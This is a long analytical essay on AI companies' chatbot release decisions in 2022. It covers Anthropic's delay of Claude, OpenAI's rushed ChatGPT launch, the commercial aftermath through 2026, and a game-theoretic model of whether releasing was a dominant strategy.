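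The delay also fits the paper's definition only loosely. The sender of a costly signal is supposed to lose something if it backs down, but Anthropic gave up revenue by holding Claude back, so backing down would have earned it money. It had made no public promise about Claude that it could break. In 2022 outsiders knew of the decision only through rumour, so it could do little to reassure them. It worked as a signal mainly from 2023, after Anthropic had described it, and by then OpenAI's launch had met the condition for release.

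Sam Altman reprimanded Toner over the paper at a meeting, according to Futurism, which relied on a New York Times report of an email. He said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over a data breach. His reported complaint did not concern the paper's reasoning. Toner reportedly told the board that she had been writing for an academic audience and wished she had phrased parts of it better.

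The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and some accounts treated the paper as a main cause. In an interview that Fortune (2024) reported, Toner said that matters came to a head after the paper, but that the four directors who fired him had concluded over years that they could not believe what he told them. Altman thought praise of a competitor's restraint could hurt OpenAI, which suggests that a reputation for restraint had commercial value. If so, the delay is a somewhat weaker signal of Anthropic's sincerity.

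### What OpenAI may have known

Critics of Anthropic have a more practical objection, that the company kept Claude from the public without keeping it secret from competitors. In an online discussion of the 2023 statement, one critic claimed that word of Claude's capabilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and guessed there was about a 30% chance that ChatGPT existed in large part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The critic offered no evidence for the leak. Reuters later gave the claim some support, reporting in 2026 that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot had reached Altman in mid-November 2022.

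If the critic was right, OpenAI still had a reason to hurry even though Anthropic withheld Claude. Someone at OpenAI might have heard that a rival had a strong chatbot without hearing that the rival meant to keep it in the laboratory. Anthropic may then have faced a hurrying competitor while having no product of its own on the market.

A defender of Anthropic replied that the company may have shown restraint even if OpenAI felt pressure from it. The defender ranked the options from least to most by how much they speed up AI development: building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, promoting one with public demonstrations, and releasing one to customers. On this ranking, Anthropic was in the middle when it could have gone straight to releasing its system to customers, and OpenAI set off the wave of public excitement.

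I find the reply convincing about who deserves the blame for the launch, but it concedes a good deal about the effect. Another participant pointed out that an action can be very harmful even if worse ones were available. Others noted that knowing something is possible is often most of what a competitor needs, so secrecy about a working chatbot would be fragile however carefully a company kept it. Some critics say the pressure starts earlier, because Anthropic adds to it whenever it builds a frontier model, released or not. Anthropic still gives the answer it gave in 2023, that it considers such models necessary for safety research and accepts that building them carries this risk.

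## Why did OpenAI release ChatGPT when it did?

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI was also holding back a chatbot, because its executives doubted that people wanted one. In mid-November they changed their minds and gave staff about two weeks to release it. People who worked there have given several reasons for the release, of which the fear that a rival would release a chatbot first best explains the hurry.

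### The chatbot OpenAI had shelved

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 OpenAI project to build a tool that could search the internet and write answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team liked WebGPT's conversational format and built a similar interface for GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3. Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI also wanted to improve its language models by rewarding good replies, and that conversations would supply a constant stream of reactions to learn from.

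Early testers didn't take to the chatbot. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that they didn't know what they were supposed to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. In a Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025), Brockman admitted, "None of us were that enamored by it". By Forbes' account, Altman and his colleagues shelved the general chatbot that autumn and returned to it in November, after the specialised products had failed to catch on inside the company.

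The Verge describes one more encouraging trial, with about 50 friends and relatives of the team. Liam Fedus, an OpenAI researcher, recalled that about a tenth of them, or five people, used the chatbot every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team only later saw this as a sign that people would keep using the chatbot.

Safety and the fear of starting a race don't appear in any of these accounts as reasons for shelving the chatbot. Like Google and Anthropic, OpenAI was keeping a working chatbot from the public, but signs of strong demand or worrying news about a competitor could easily overturn its reason for doing so.

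### The two-week order

OpenAI's main project in 2022 was GPT-4, a much stronger model that was nearly ready by November. According to four unnamed people cited in a Reuters report that Daily Sabah carried in 2026, some employees were working on a "super-assistant" while OpenAI co-founder John Schulman separately worked on a chat interface. At one point OpenAI officials considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. Then the rumours about Anthropic's chatbot reached Altman. One of the four people recalled the change of plan as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

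The New York Times had told a similar story in February 2023, in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted. Three people familiar with OpenAI's work said the company had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Some executives then worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They told staff to update the unreleased GPT-3.5 chatbot instead, and ChatGPT appeared thirteen days later, which dates the order to about 17 November. The article doesn't name the rivals. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, reports the same rumours about Anthropic as Reuters does, and adds that Anthropic was not planning an imminent release.

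These accounts all date from after the launch, but an earlier email shows Altman thinking about rivals in the same way. On 1 October 2022 he wrote to OpenAI's board about a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", meaning Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He thought a release would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email became public through a lawsuit, and Willison quotes it.

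The email shows that six weeks before ChatGPT launched, Altman saw early release as a way to weaken competitors. It concerns a different product, so it doesn't prove why OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Altman also expected a release to make others less likely to follow, but ChatGPT had the opposite effect.

People at OpenAI kept arguing about whether to release the chatbot after the order. In OpenAI's (2025) podcast about the launch, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen said there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch at all. If he remembers this correctly, the rumour led OpenAI to prepare the chatbot for release, but executives could still have cancelled the launch because its answers weren't good enough.

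### The other reasons on record

OpenAI said publicly that it released ChatGPT to get feedback. In its launch post, the company invited people to help it learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, and offered winners of a feedback contest up to $500 in API credit. According to the New York Times, OpenAI executives also thought that reactions to the older model would help them improve GPT-4. This is a good reason to release a chatbot before GPT-4, since feedback that arrived after GPT-4's launch would have been too late to improve the version people first saw.

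The post also called ChatGPT the latest step in "iterative deployment", OpenAI's doctrine that a company should release AI systems gradually, so that society can adapt and the company can learn from mistakes while the systems are still fairly weak. Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, still described it as the best way to make an AI system safe. *Reflections* doesn't mention Anthropic. It traces ChatGPT to OpenAI's "playground", a page where developers could try its models. The company had noticed that developers enjoyed talking to the model, and thought that a demo would show people something important about the future.

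A company that holds this doctrine sees some value in releasing its models regardless of what its rivals do. But OpenAI had already followed the doctrine with GPT-3 and with Codex, a model that writes computer code, and still left the chatbot unreleased for months. The doctrine therefore better explains OpenAI's willingness to release a chatbot than the sudden order to do so in November.

Stable Diffusion comes closer to explaining the date. Forbes reported that OpenAI reversed its decision as tools like Stable Diffusion were causing interest in AI to explode. OpenAI had its own image generator, DALL-E 2, but some executives, including Altman, thought its many safeguards were heavy-handed, according to the New York Times. The success of image generators was evidence that the public would play with an imperfect AI tool. Stability AI's part in that success also gave OpenAI another reason to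 fear rivals, because it showed that a competitor could take some of the attention.

Kahn raised the more cynical possibility that OpenAI, which was raising a large sum at the time, released ChatGPT to impress investors. OpenAI called the timing coincidental. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion, but staff who thought the chatbot might get 50,000 users probably didn't see it as a way to win such a deal.

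The approaching holidays also affected the timing. Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT, said on OpenAI's podcast that they were a "natural forcing function" for getting something out. The podcast's host recalled that anything that missed a certain point in November typically would not come out until February. The holidays gave executives a practical reason to launch at the end of November rather than in mid-December, but they don't explain the earlier decision not to wait for GPT-4.

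The hurry left less time for checks. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans, and Christina Kim, a researcher, told The Verge that much of the system already existed but that nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities. The team spent much of the sprint on red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The public release was going to be a much larger test than this private one. Turley said the sprint took ten days, in Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT*, while others count thirteen days or two weeks.

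### What OpenAI expected

Chatbots had a poor record. Meta had released one called BlenderBot a few months earlier, and it had flopped. Its next public language model, Galactica, was meant for scientific text, and Meta withdrew it after three days because it was producing false research. VentureBeat dates Galactica's release to two weeks before ChatGPT's, so Meta withdrew it at about the time OpenAI's staff got their order. OpenAI had also shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest.

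ChatGPT also did not seem new to the people who had built it. Its underlying model had been available for months, and OpenAI's podcast host recalled that the model scored about the same on tests with or without the chat interface. Brockman wrote a year later that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, Business Insider reported.

In a Slack poll, OpenAI employees guessed how many users the chatbot would get. Most answers fell between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues called a suggestion of one million wildly optimistic. Willison (2023) quotes an Atlantic article on a betting pool for the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Many employees who weren't involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch.

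OpenAI's behaviour at the time supports the story that it did not expect ChatGPT's enormous success, although people may exaggerate their surprise after the fact. Executives called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview", and Altman's announcement described it as an early demo with many limitations. Turley said on the podcast that nothing was really set up to run a product. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while OpenAI's researchers slept, and the company later ran out of database connections and of the chips that run the model.

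ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Brockman announced in December that it had reached two million, and Altman, who thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth, asked him to delete the post. Two people who knew Altman's views told the New York Times that he feared a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations for later models. Around the same time, he said at OpenAI's Christmas party that the interest would die down.

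The best-known figure for the next stage, 100 million users in two months, is an outside estimate. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) attributes it to analysts at the bank UBS, who used data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb to estimate monthly active users in January 2023. They also estimated 13 million different visitors a day. At about the same time, two people with knowledge of the figures told the New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly 5 million visits a day. The two daily figures can't both be right for the same days, because a site can't have more visitors than visits. Even 30 million is 300 times the highest bet, although the bet covered only the first week.

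OpenAI's low expectations show what its executives thought they could gain or risk by releasing ChatGPT. They expected a modest audience from releasing alone, and none of them is on record as expecting to set off a race. Amodei later said he had feared that releasing Claude would start one. The two companies were considering nearly the same action but had opposite beliefs about how big its effects would be.

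### What the board knew

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and was supposed to keep it to its mission. Helen Toner, a director when ChatGPT launched, said in a 2024 podcast that management had not told the board about it in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and knew about the launch, so she must have meant the outside members.

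Toner repeated the claim in a video deposition, heard in court in May 2026, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Robertson and Lopatto reported in The Verge that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a slightly different version from Business Insider, in which she first learned of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. She did not hear of it from Altman in either version.

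A second former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, but she gave her account two years before the trial, and the two women agree on the main point. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the court dismissed Musk's claims, but they concerned OpenAI's turn to profit, so the verdict doesn't settle what the board knew.

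Altman evidently thought that some releases were the board's business, because he had written to the directors on 1 October about his plan to release a small open model and had promised to discuss it at their next meeting. He might simply not have thought to tell them about ChatGPT, a research demo of an older model that he expected few people to use. Whatever the reason for his silence, the outside directors had no chance to ask how reliable the rumour about Anthropic was or whether beating Anthropic was worth the hurry.

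### Pre-emption on a mistaken belief

OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot in early 2023 anyway, but it seems to have launched about three and a half months earlier because of a rumour that a rival might release one soon.

Altman was right that Anthropic had a chatbot but wrong to think it might be about to release it, since by Amodei's account Anthropic did not want to go first. Anthropic offered Claude to customers in March 2023, the month in which OpenAI had considered launching its assistant. But it did so only after ChatGPT had in effect met Anthropic's condition for a release, so the date doesn't show that Altman's fear was justified.

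Acting on the rumour could still have been reasonable even if Altman wasn't sure that Anthropic was about to launch. Suppose that being first was worth 10 to OpenAI, and that the harm from launching early, through rushed work and possible embarrassment, was 1. Launching early was then worthwhile if the chance that a rival would otherwise have got there first was above one in ten. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's low expectations suggest that it did think the harm would be small. It already had the model, and a flop that few people noticed would have done little damage.

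The evidence that fear of rivals hastened the launch is fairly strong. The New York Times reported it within about two months, before ChatGPT's origins had become part of a public feud, and Altman's email shows the same reasoning. The evidence that the rival was Anthropic is weaker. Reuters published its account in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to go public first, and its four sources are anonymous. Some of them may also have talked to the New York Times or to Hao, in which case the reports are not fully independent. Reuters also reports that Altman had heard about Anthropic's project, but not when he expected it to come out. He may therefore have been guarding against an unknown release date, though it is more likely that he was wrong about Anthropic's plans.

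The main rival account comes from two named sources, Fedus and Kim, who told The Verge that Schulman cast the deciding vote and that he and Altman both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Their account matches the Reuters one on the date, about two weeks before the end of November, and in both Altman pressed for an early release. The accounts differ on who decided and why. Fedus and Kim worked on ChatGPT and were still at OpenAI when they spoke, so they had reason to prefer a story about the mission to one about fear of a competitor, and they may not have known what Altman had heard. Schulman, who later went to work for Anthropic, is better placed than they are to say what decided the date, but he didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Inside Retail's copy of the report.

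## What did waiting gain, and what did it cost?

By keeping their chatbots private in 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably delayed the first hugely popular one by months rather than years. Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer chatbots as a result. It has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world, but that doesn't show how large the loss was.

### How long was the delay?

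In his February 2026 interview, as NDTV reported it, Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" because Anthropic waited instead of releasing Claude first. Perrigo puts the decision to withhold Claude about three months before ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic dates the first Claude to spring 2022, which would allow a longer gain, but companies rarely release a model as soon as they finish training it.

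If OpenAI had not launched in November, the public might have waited only a few months longer. OpenAI had considered launching its assistant in March 2023. In October 2025, at the software company Salesforce's annual conference, Dreamforce, Pichai described what Google would have done "in a different world". According to Goldman, he said "we would've probably launched our chatbot maybe a few months down the line".

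| Suppose that | The first popular chatbot arrives | Compared with ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude as soon as it can | Late summer 2022 | About three months earlier |
| OpenAI keeps to the later date | March 2023 | About three and a half months later |
| OpenAI doesn't launch and Google goes first | No date given | "A few months" later |

All of this comes from people with a stake in the answer. Amodei has an interest in claiming a large gain, since it would make an expensive decision look worthwhile. But he claimed only a few months and said "probably", which makes his account more credible.

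Pichai, by contrast, had an interest in making Google's delay sound short, since losing by a few months sounds like bad luck. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff had just reminded the crowd that Google was the leader in AI before "this little company in San Francisco" overtook it. Pichai's estimate also looks short because Google needed almost four months to open Bard to sign-ups even during an internal emergency, which would not have happened without ChatGPT. He said in the same interview that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues". Google on its own would probably have taken longer than he suggested.

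The March 2023 date is the most useful of the three because it specifies a month. It rests on four anonymous sources and was only one option that OpenAI officials considered, and the release could have been delayed. But GPT-4, which was to come out alongside the assistant, did appear in March 2023, so any delay would probably have been small.

The evidence therefore supports a delay of months, though it doesn't settle whether it was three or eight. It doesn't support a delay of years, because OpenAI had a date in mind and Character.AI had already opened its chatbots to the public.

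Even the smaller gain assumes that Claude would have been a hit in 2022. Nobody at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be one, and Meta's BlenderBot had just flopped. If Claude, coming from an unknown company of 50 people, would have drawn only modest attention, then Anthropic's restraint gained the world nothing, because there was no shock to postpone.

If Reuters is right that rumours about Claude made Altman hurry, then Anthropic brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months just by having a chatbot that people talked about. Anthropic's decision not to release it had delayed the first launch by about three months. Amodei's estimate doesn't include the effect of the rumours, because he compares withholding Claude with releasing it. Compared with a world in which Anthropic had built no chatbot in 2022, waiting may have gained nothing.

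### What the months were worth

Delaying a release helps only if somebody uses the extra time. Perrigo reported that Anthropic chose to continue internal safety testing, but not what the testing found or whether Anthropic changed the model because of it. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic spent part of the remaining time on the product. Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic*, a look back at the decision for the Indian magazine Open, that partners such as Notion had been trying Claude for months by March 2023. Such trials can attract customers as well as reveal dangerous behaviour.

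OpenAI had more to gain from extra time than Anthropic did. If OpenAI had launched in March, it would have had time for the security testing it skipped during the two-week sprint, but it would have missed several months of user feedback before GPT-4 came out.

Delaying a launch doesn't necessarily slow research. While everyone waits, the overhang Amodei described keeps growing, which is the gap between what laboratories have and what the public has seen. OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4 by November 2022 and released it in the month it had planned, so the ChatGPT launch doesn't seem to have changed that date. If everyone had held back until March 2023, the public's first popular chatbot might well have run on GPT-4, and people would have seen a later but bigger jump in capability.

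The November launch did speed up the flow of money and attention into AI. Perrigo describes a "frenzy of hype and investment" that reshaped the industry, which Amodei had wanted to avoid. But the frenzy also helped people who worry about AI because, in Perrigo's account, ChatGPT alerted regulators to the possibility that advanced AI could be catastrophically risky. In July 2023 Amodei told US senators that systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025. He had held such worries for years, and Altman and others were giving similar warnings.

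Suppose, for illustration, that governments need two years after the first public shock to write useful rules. If waiting delays both the shock and dangerous systems by three months, governments have as long to prepare as before. If it delays the shock by three months but dangerous systems by only one, because the laboratories keep training in private, governments lose two months of preparation. On this argument, an early shock from a fairly weak chatbot is better than a late one from a strong chatbot.

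The argument fails if the shock itself speeds up development enough. If the investment that followed ChatGPT brought dangerous systems forward by a year, an earlier start on regulation would hardly make up for it. The estimates of delay don't help answer this question, because they all concern the date of a product launch. Senate testimony is evidence that politicians were listening, but it doesn't show that anyone was safer.

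### What Anthropic and Google lost

Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". Perrigo had already put the cost at billions of dollars, though he gave no calculation. That scale is plausible, since Goldman reported that OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025, and even a modest share of that business over a few years would come to billions.

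But Anthropic ceded the lead only if it would otherwise have had it. Users crashed OpenAI's site even though OpenAI had Microsoft's computing power behind it, and Anthropic was in a weaker position. According to Singh, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic in April 2022, and FTX collapsed nineteen days before ChatGPT came out. An early hit would have helped Anthropic find new investors then, but the company would also have needed money and chips to serve millions of users.

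The late launch doesn't explain all of the loss, because some of it dates from after Anthropic stopped waiting. In March 2023 Anthropic gave Claude only to customers who asked for access, while OpenAI gave access to anyone. Amodei also benefits if the loss looks large, as he does with the gain, because a bigger sacrifice reflects better on him. But the Reuters report, as republished by Inside Retail, supports him on the main point. Reuters found that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, and that around late 2024 Amodei redirected researchers to models that reason step by step after seeing OpenAI succeed with them.

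Nobody at Google has said how much the company lost by waiting. Pichai told the Dreamforce audience that he was excited when ChatGPT launched because he "knew the window had shifted", and he compared the moment to the sudden arrival of YouTube and Instagram. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because Google bought YouTube and Facebook bought Instagram, whereas OpenAI already had Microsoft as its partner.

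Google's most embarrassing moments came after it stopped waiting. Goldman recalls the backlash over inaccurate text and images from the first Gemini models, which Google introduced in December 2023, and the AI answers in its search engine that included advice to eat glue and rocks. These problems resulted from releasing the products, and perhaps from rushing them.

### Where the companies stood in late 2026

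On 1 December 2025, three years and a day after ChatGPT's launch, Altman declared a "code red" of his own. He told staff in a memo that he was moving resources into improving ChatGPT and delaying other projects, including advertising. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote. Two weeks earlier Google had released Gemini 3, which did well on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, and had immediately added it to its search engine.

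ChatGPT was still far ahead when Altman wrote the memo. OpenAI was reporting 800 million users a week and Google 650 million a month for the Gemini app, and a monthly count is the more generous of the two, since it includes people who drop in once. Google has closed much of the gap since then. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on 28 October 2026 that the app had passed a billion monthly users, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Rijo also cites estimates by Comscore, a measurement firm, of how Americans divide their prompts among seven AI assistants:

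| Share of US prompts | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini | 17% | 30% |
| The other five, including Claude | 13% | 20% |

Comscore didn't disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, so differences of a few points mean little, but a 20-point fall in five months is unlikely to be noise. The table is also consistent with Amodei's remark about consumers, since Claude received at most a fifth of the prompts.

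Google's recovery owes much to advantages unrelated to when it launched. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) points out that Google builds Gemini into Android, Chrome and Search, so many of its users arrived by default. Google hasn't said how it counts active users or how many people pay. Its older business has held up too. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that revenue from search and related services had grown 17% in a year and cloud revenue 82%. Whatever harm the delay did Google, chatbots had not yet shrunk the business some of its executives had feared for.

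Anthropic recovered in the business market, where it had long concentrated. Singh traces this focus to the partner trials. People had no reason to go to Claude instead of ChatGPT, but someone already working in Notion could use Claude there. According to Reuters, the balance with OpenAI shifted in Anthropic's favor in late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool. OpenAI has since put more effort into business software and its own coding product.

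*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the nine months to September 2026, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier. Roughly $17 billion of that came in the third quarter. The total is hard to compare with OpenAI's because Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay, including the part it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google. OpenAI considers that figure inflated.

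Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in valuation by June, when Fortune (2026) reported a funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. It went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026), and its shares closed the day 17% above the offer price of $83 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

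### Why later success doesn't show that waiting was free

We can't tell from Anthropic's share price on 19 November whether waiting cost the company money, because nobody knows what it would have been worth if it had released Claude in 2022. If an early launch would have made it a $2.5 trillion company, waiting cost it a trillion dollars. If an early launch would have gone badly and left it worth $1 trillion, waiting earned it half a trillion.

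Waiting may even have helped Anthropic by steering it towards business customers and giving it a reputation for caution that they liked. But a popular consumer chatbot would not necessarily have kept Anthropic out of the business market, since OpenAI had one and is now pursuing the same customers.

Both companies also did well by giving up restraint. Google's comeback rests on Gemini 3 and Anthropic's on Claude Code, both launched into a race the companies had joined in 2023. Each had held back alone for less than four months after ChatGPT. Their results are some evidence of how much a short delay hurts a company, but very little evidence of S, the payoff from holding back while a rival releases, when the holding back lasts for years.

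Anthropic's comeback also depended on the boom that Amodei had feared starting. Investors put tens of billions of dollars into the company because ChatGPT's success had led them to believe chatbots were a huge business. Anthropic would not have raised that money if everyone had kept holding back, so its present value doesn't measure the reward of restraint.

The share price also doesn't fully measure what Anthropic says it wants. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, gives its mission as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". For that mission, waiting gained at most a few months before the race began. Anthropic seems reluctant to act alone to gain more time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will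 take the other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does too.

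## Was releasing the better choice whatever rivals did?

In 2026, Anthropic declines to slow down alone on the grounds that a company that holds back while others press ahead gives up its position and protects nobody. People make the same argument about 2022. If it had been true of chatbots before ChatGPT as well as after, releasing would have been a dominant strategy.

### The argument at its strongest

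Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT but waited to release it, and lost the consumer market to OpenAI. Google waited longer and needed about three years to catch up. Both companies had to follow OpenAI, because staying out would not have brought back the situation before ChatGPT. The reward for releasing first had always existed, so the companies' restraint was going to last only until one of them pursued it.

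Several people have made parts of this case. Amodei told Perrigo, "I don't want us to be in this impossible prisoner's dilemma." Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than its competitors. Singh writes that once ChatGPT was out, keeping Claude private could do little to slow OpenAI down. The Reuters report, in BNN Bloomberg's copy titled *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), opens with the claim that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

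The same reasoning appears in arguments about much stronger systems. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) writes that leaders of AI companies excuse building technology they consider dangerous by saying that they can't stop its development but can race more safely than their competitors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself.

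Most of this is evidence that releasing was better than holding back once a rival had released (P above S), because losing ground and having to follow both describe the period after 30 November 2022. Only the reward for going first bears on whether releasing was also better if rivals held back (T above R). The best evidence of that reward's size is ChatGPT's success, which nobody had seen when Google and Anthropic were deciding. Amodei's remark about commercial pressure is weaker evidence still, since it concerns the burden of safety work at a company that already sells its models. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, told Perrigo that the company was essentially betting that safer technology would make more money, and said of competition, "Bring it on." If Clark is right, companies don't lose business through every kind of caution, though they may still lose it through a long delay.

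### What each company did

In the 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that to settle such questions he would look at what AI companies do rather than what they say.

| Company | While its main rivals held back | After a rival released |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Held back from 2020, allowing only narrow demonstrations | Announced Bard within 10 weeks and opened sign-ups within 16 |
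| Anthropic | Held back from mid-2022 | Offered Claude to customers within 15 weeks |
| OpenAI | Shelved its chatbot, considered a launch in March 2023, then released in November 2022 because it believed a rival was about to | Never faced this choice |

The right-hand column is good evidence that P was above S for Google and Anthropic, since both released within four months despite differing in size, business and stated aims. In March 2023 Anthropic argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the best ones. It also wanted to build the know-how to put safety research into real products as quickly as possible. Staying out of a market its rivals had entered would have hurt these aims as well as its revenue.

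Together, the middle and right-hand columns are evidence against T being greater than R for either company. Let q again be the probability that a company assigns to its rivals holding back. Its expected gain from releasing is then q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S). After ChatGPT, q was zero and both companies released, so P − S was positive. Before ChatGPT, both held back, so the sum must have been negative. Since P − S was positive, T − R must have been negative.

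Suppose P − S was 2 and Google put a 90% chance on its rivals holding back. Then 0.9(T − R) + 0.2 was less than zero, so R was higher than T by more than 0.22. If Google thought the chance was only 50%, R must have been higher by more than 2. The more a company that waited expected a rival to release, the more it must have disliked going first.

This calculation assumes each company chooses once, but a company that held back could still release a few months later. The result still holds if releasing late was no better than releasing at the same time as the rival. For Anthropic it was worse, if Amodei is right that the company lost its lead with consumers by waiting. Google might have preferred to let another company take the criticism for the first flawed chatbot, in which case it could have waited even with T above R. But nobody at Google has described such a plan.

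ChatGPT wasn't the first public chatbot of 2022. Meta, one of Google's largest competitors, had released BlenderBot, and Character.AI had opened its service, but neither Google nor Anthropic responded to these launches. Both companies held back when no one had released a chatbot, and still did when someone had released an unsuccessful or little-noticed one. They changed course because millions of people used a rival's chatbot. A dominant strategy has to be best in all of these situations, but Google and Anthropic chose to release in only one.

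### The one company whose conduct resembles dominance

Of the three companies, only OpenAI released while its main rivals were holding back. This would suggest that T was above R for OpenAI if it believed they would keep holding back, but Altman had heard that Anthropic had a chatbot and seems to have thought it might launch soon.

A release made under such a belief reveals little. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S) was presumably positive, but the sum can be positive without both parts being positive. With the illustrative stag hunt numbers, OpenAI would have launched if it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that Anthropic was about to, even if it would have preferred everyone to wait. Given Altman's mistake about Anthropic's plans, the launch is still evidence, but mostly about P and S.

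OpenAI's earlier plan is better evidence about T and R. Before it heard the rumour, the company was planning to release chatbots in early 2023, and in none of the accounts did that plan depend on a rival going first. OpenAI had also sold access to GPT-3 and Codex without waiting for competitors to do the same. It seems to release its products when they are ready.

There are two reasons for doubt. Altman was already worried in October 2022 that Stability AI or someone else would release a small open model, so OpenAI may never have been planning for a world where everyone held back. OpenAI had also shelved its chatbot that autumn, while its rivals' chatbots were still private. At that point it didn't think releasing while its rivals held back was clearly better than everyone holding back. It probably did by the time it was planning to launch a product built on GPT-4, a much better model.

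Whether P was above S for OpenAI has to be inferred, because no rival released a comparable chatbot first, but the inference is easy. OpenAI canceled its Thanksgiving plans to avoid coming second, so it would hardly have kept its chatbot private if a rival had released one first. Releasing was therefore probably dominant for OpenAI from late 2022, though the evidence is a plan that anonymous sources described, and OpenAI never had to choose whether to follow a rival.

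### Would they all have preferred to wait?

A prisoner's dilemma also requires R to exceed P. This condition gets less attention than the other two, and whether it holds depends heavily on how much a company minds a race.

In a simple model, a company gains 8 by releasing alone, 4 if everyone releases, and nothing if it holds back. Any release, its own or a rival's, also starts a race that lowers its payoff by c, which stands for whatever the company dislikes about a world with competing chatbots. For Google that would include lost search business, and for Anthropic it would include danger to the public. The payoffs are then T = 8 − c for releasing alone, R = 0 if everyone holds back, P = 4 − c if everyone releases, and S = −c for holding back while a rival releases. P is always 4 above S, because the race lowers the company's payoff by c whether or not it joins. Whether T and P are above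 R depends on c.

| Cost of a race (c) | Releasing alone or all holding back? | All holding back or all releasing? | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Releasing alone (T > R) | All releasing (P > R) | Deadlock |
| Between 4 and 8 | Releasing alone (T > R) | All holding back (R > P) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 8 | All holding back (R > T) | All holding back (R > P) | Stag hunt |

Game theorists call the game deadlock when releasing is dominant and each player also prefers both releasing to neither releasing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company must mind the race enough to wish that nobody had released, but not enough to pass up the chance to go first. The model also assumes, as Amodei does, that the second release does little damage. If each new chatbot made the race much worse, S could rise above P and the game would be chicken.

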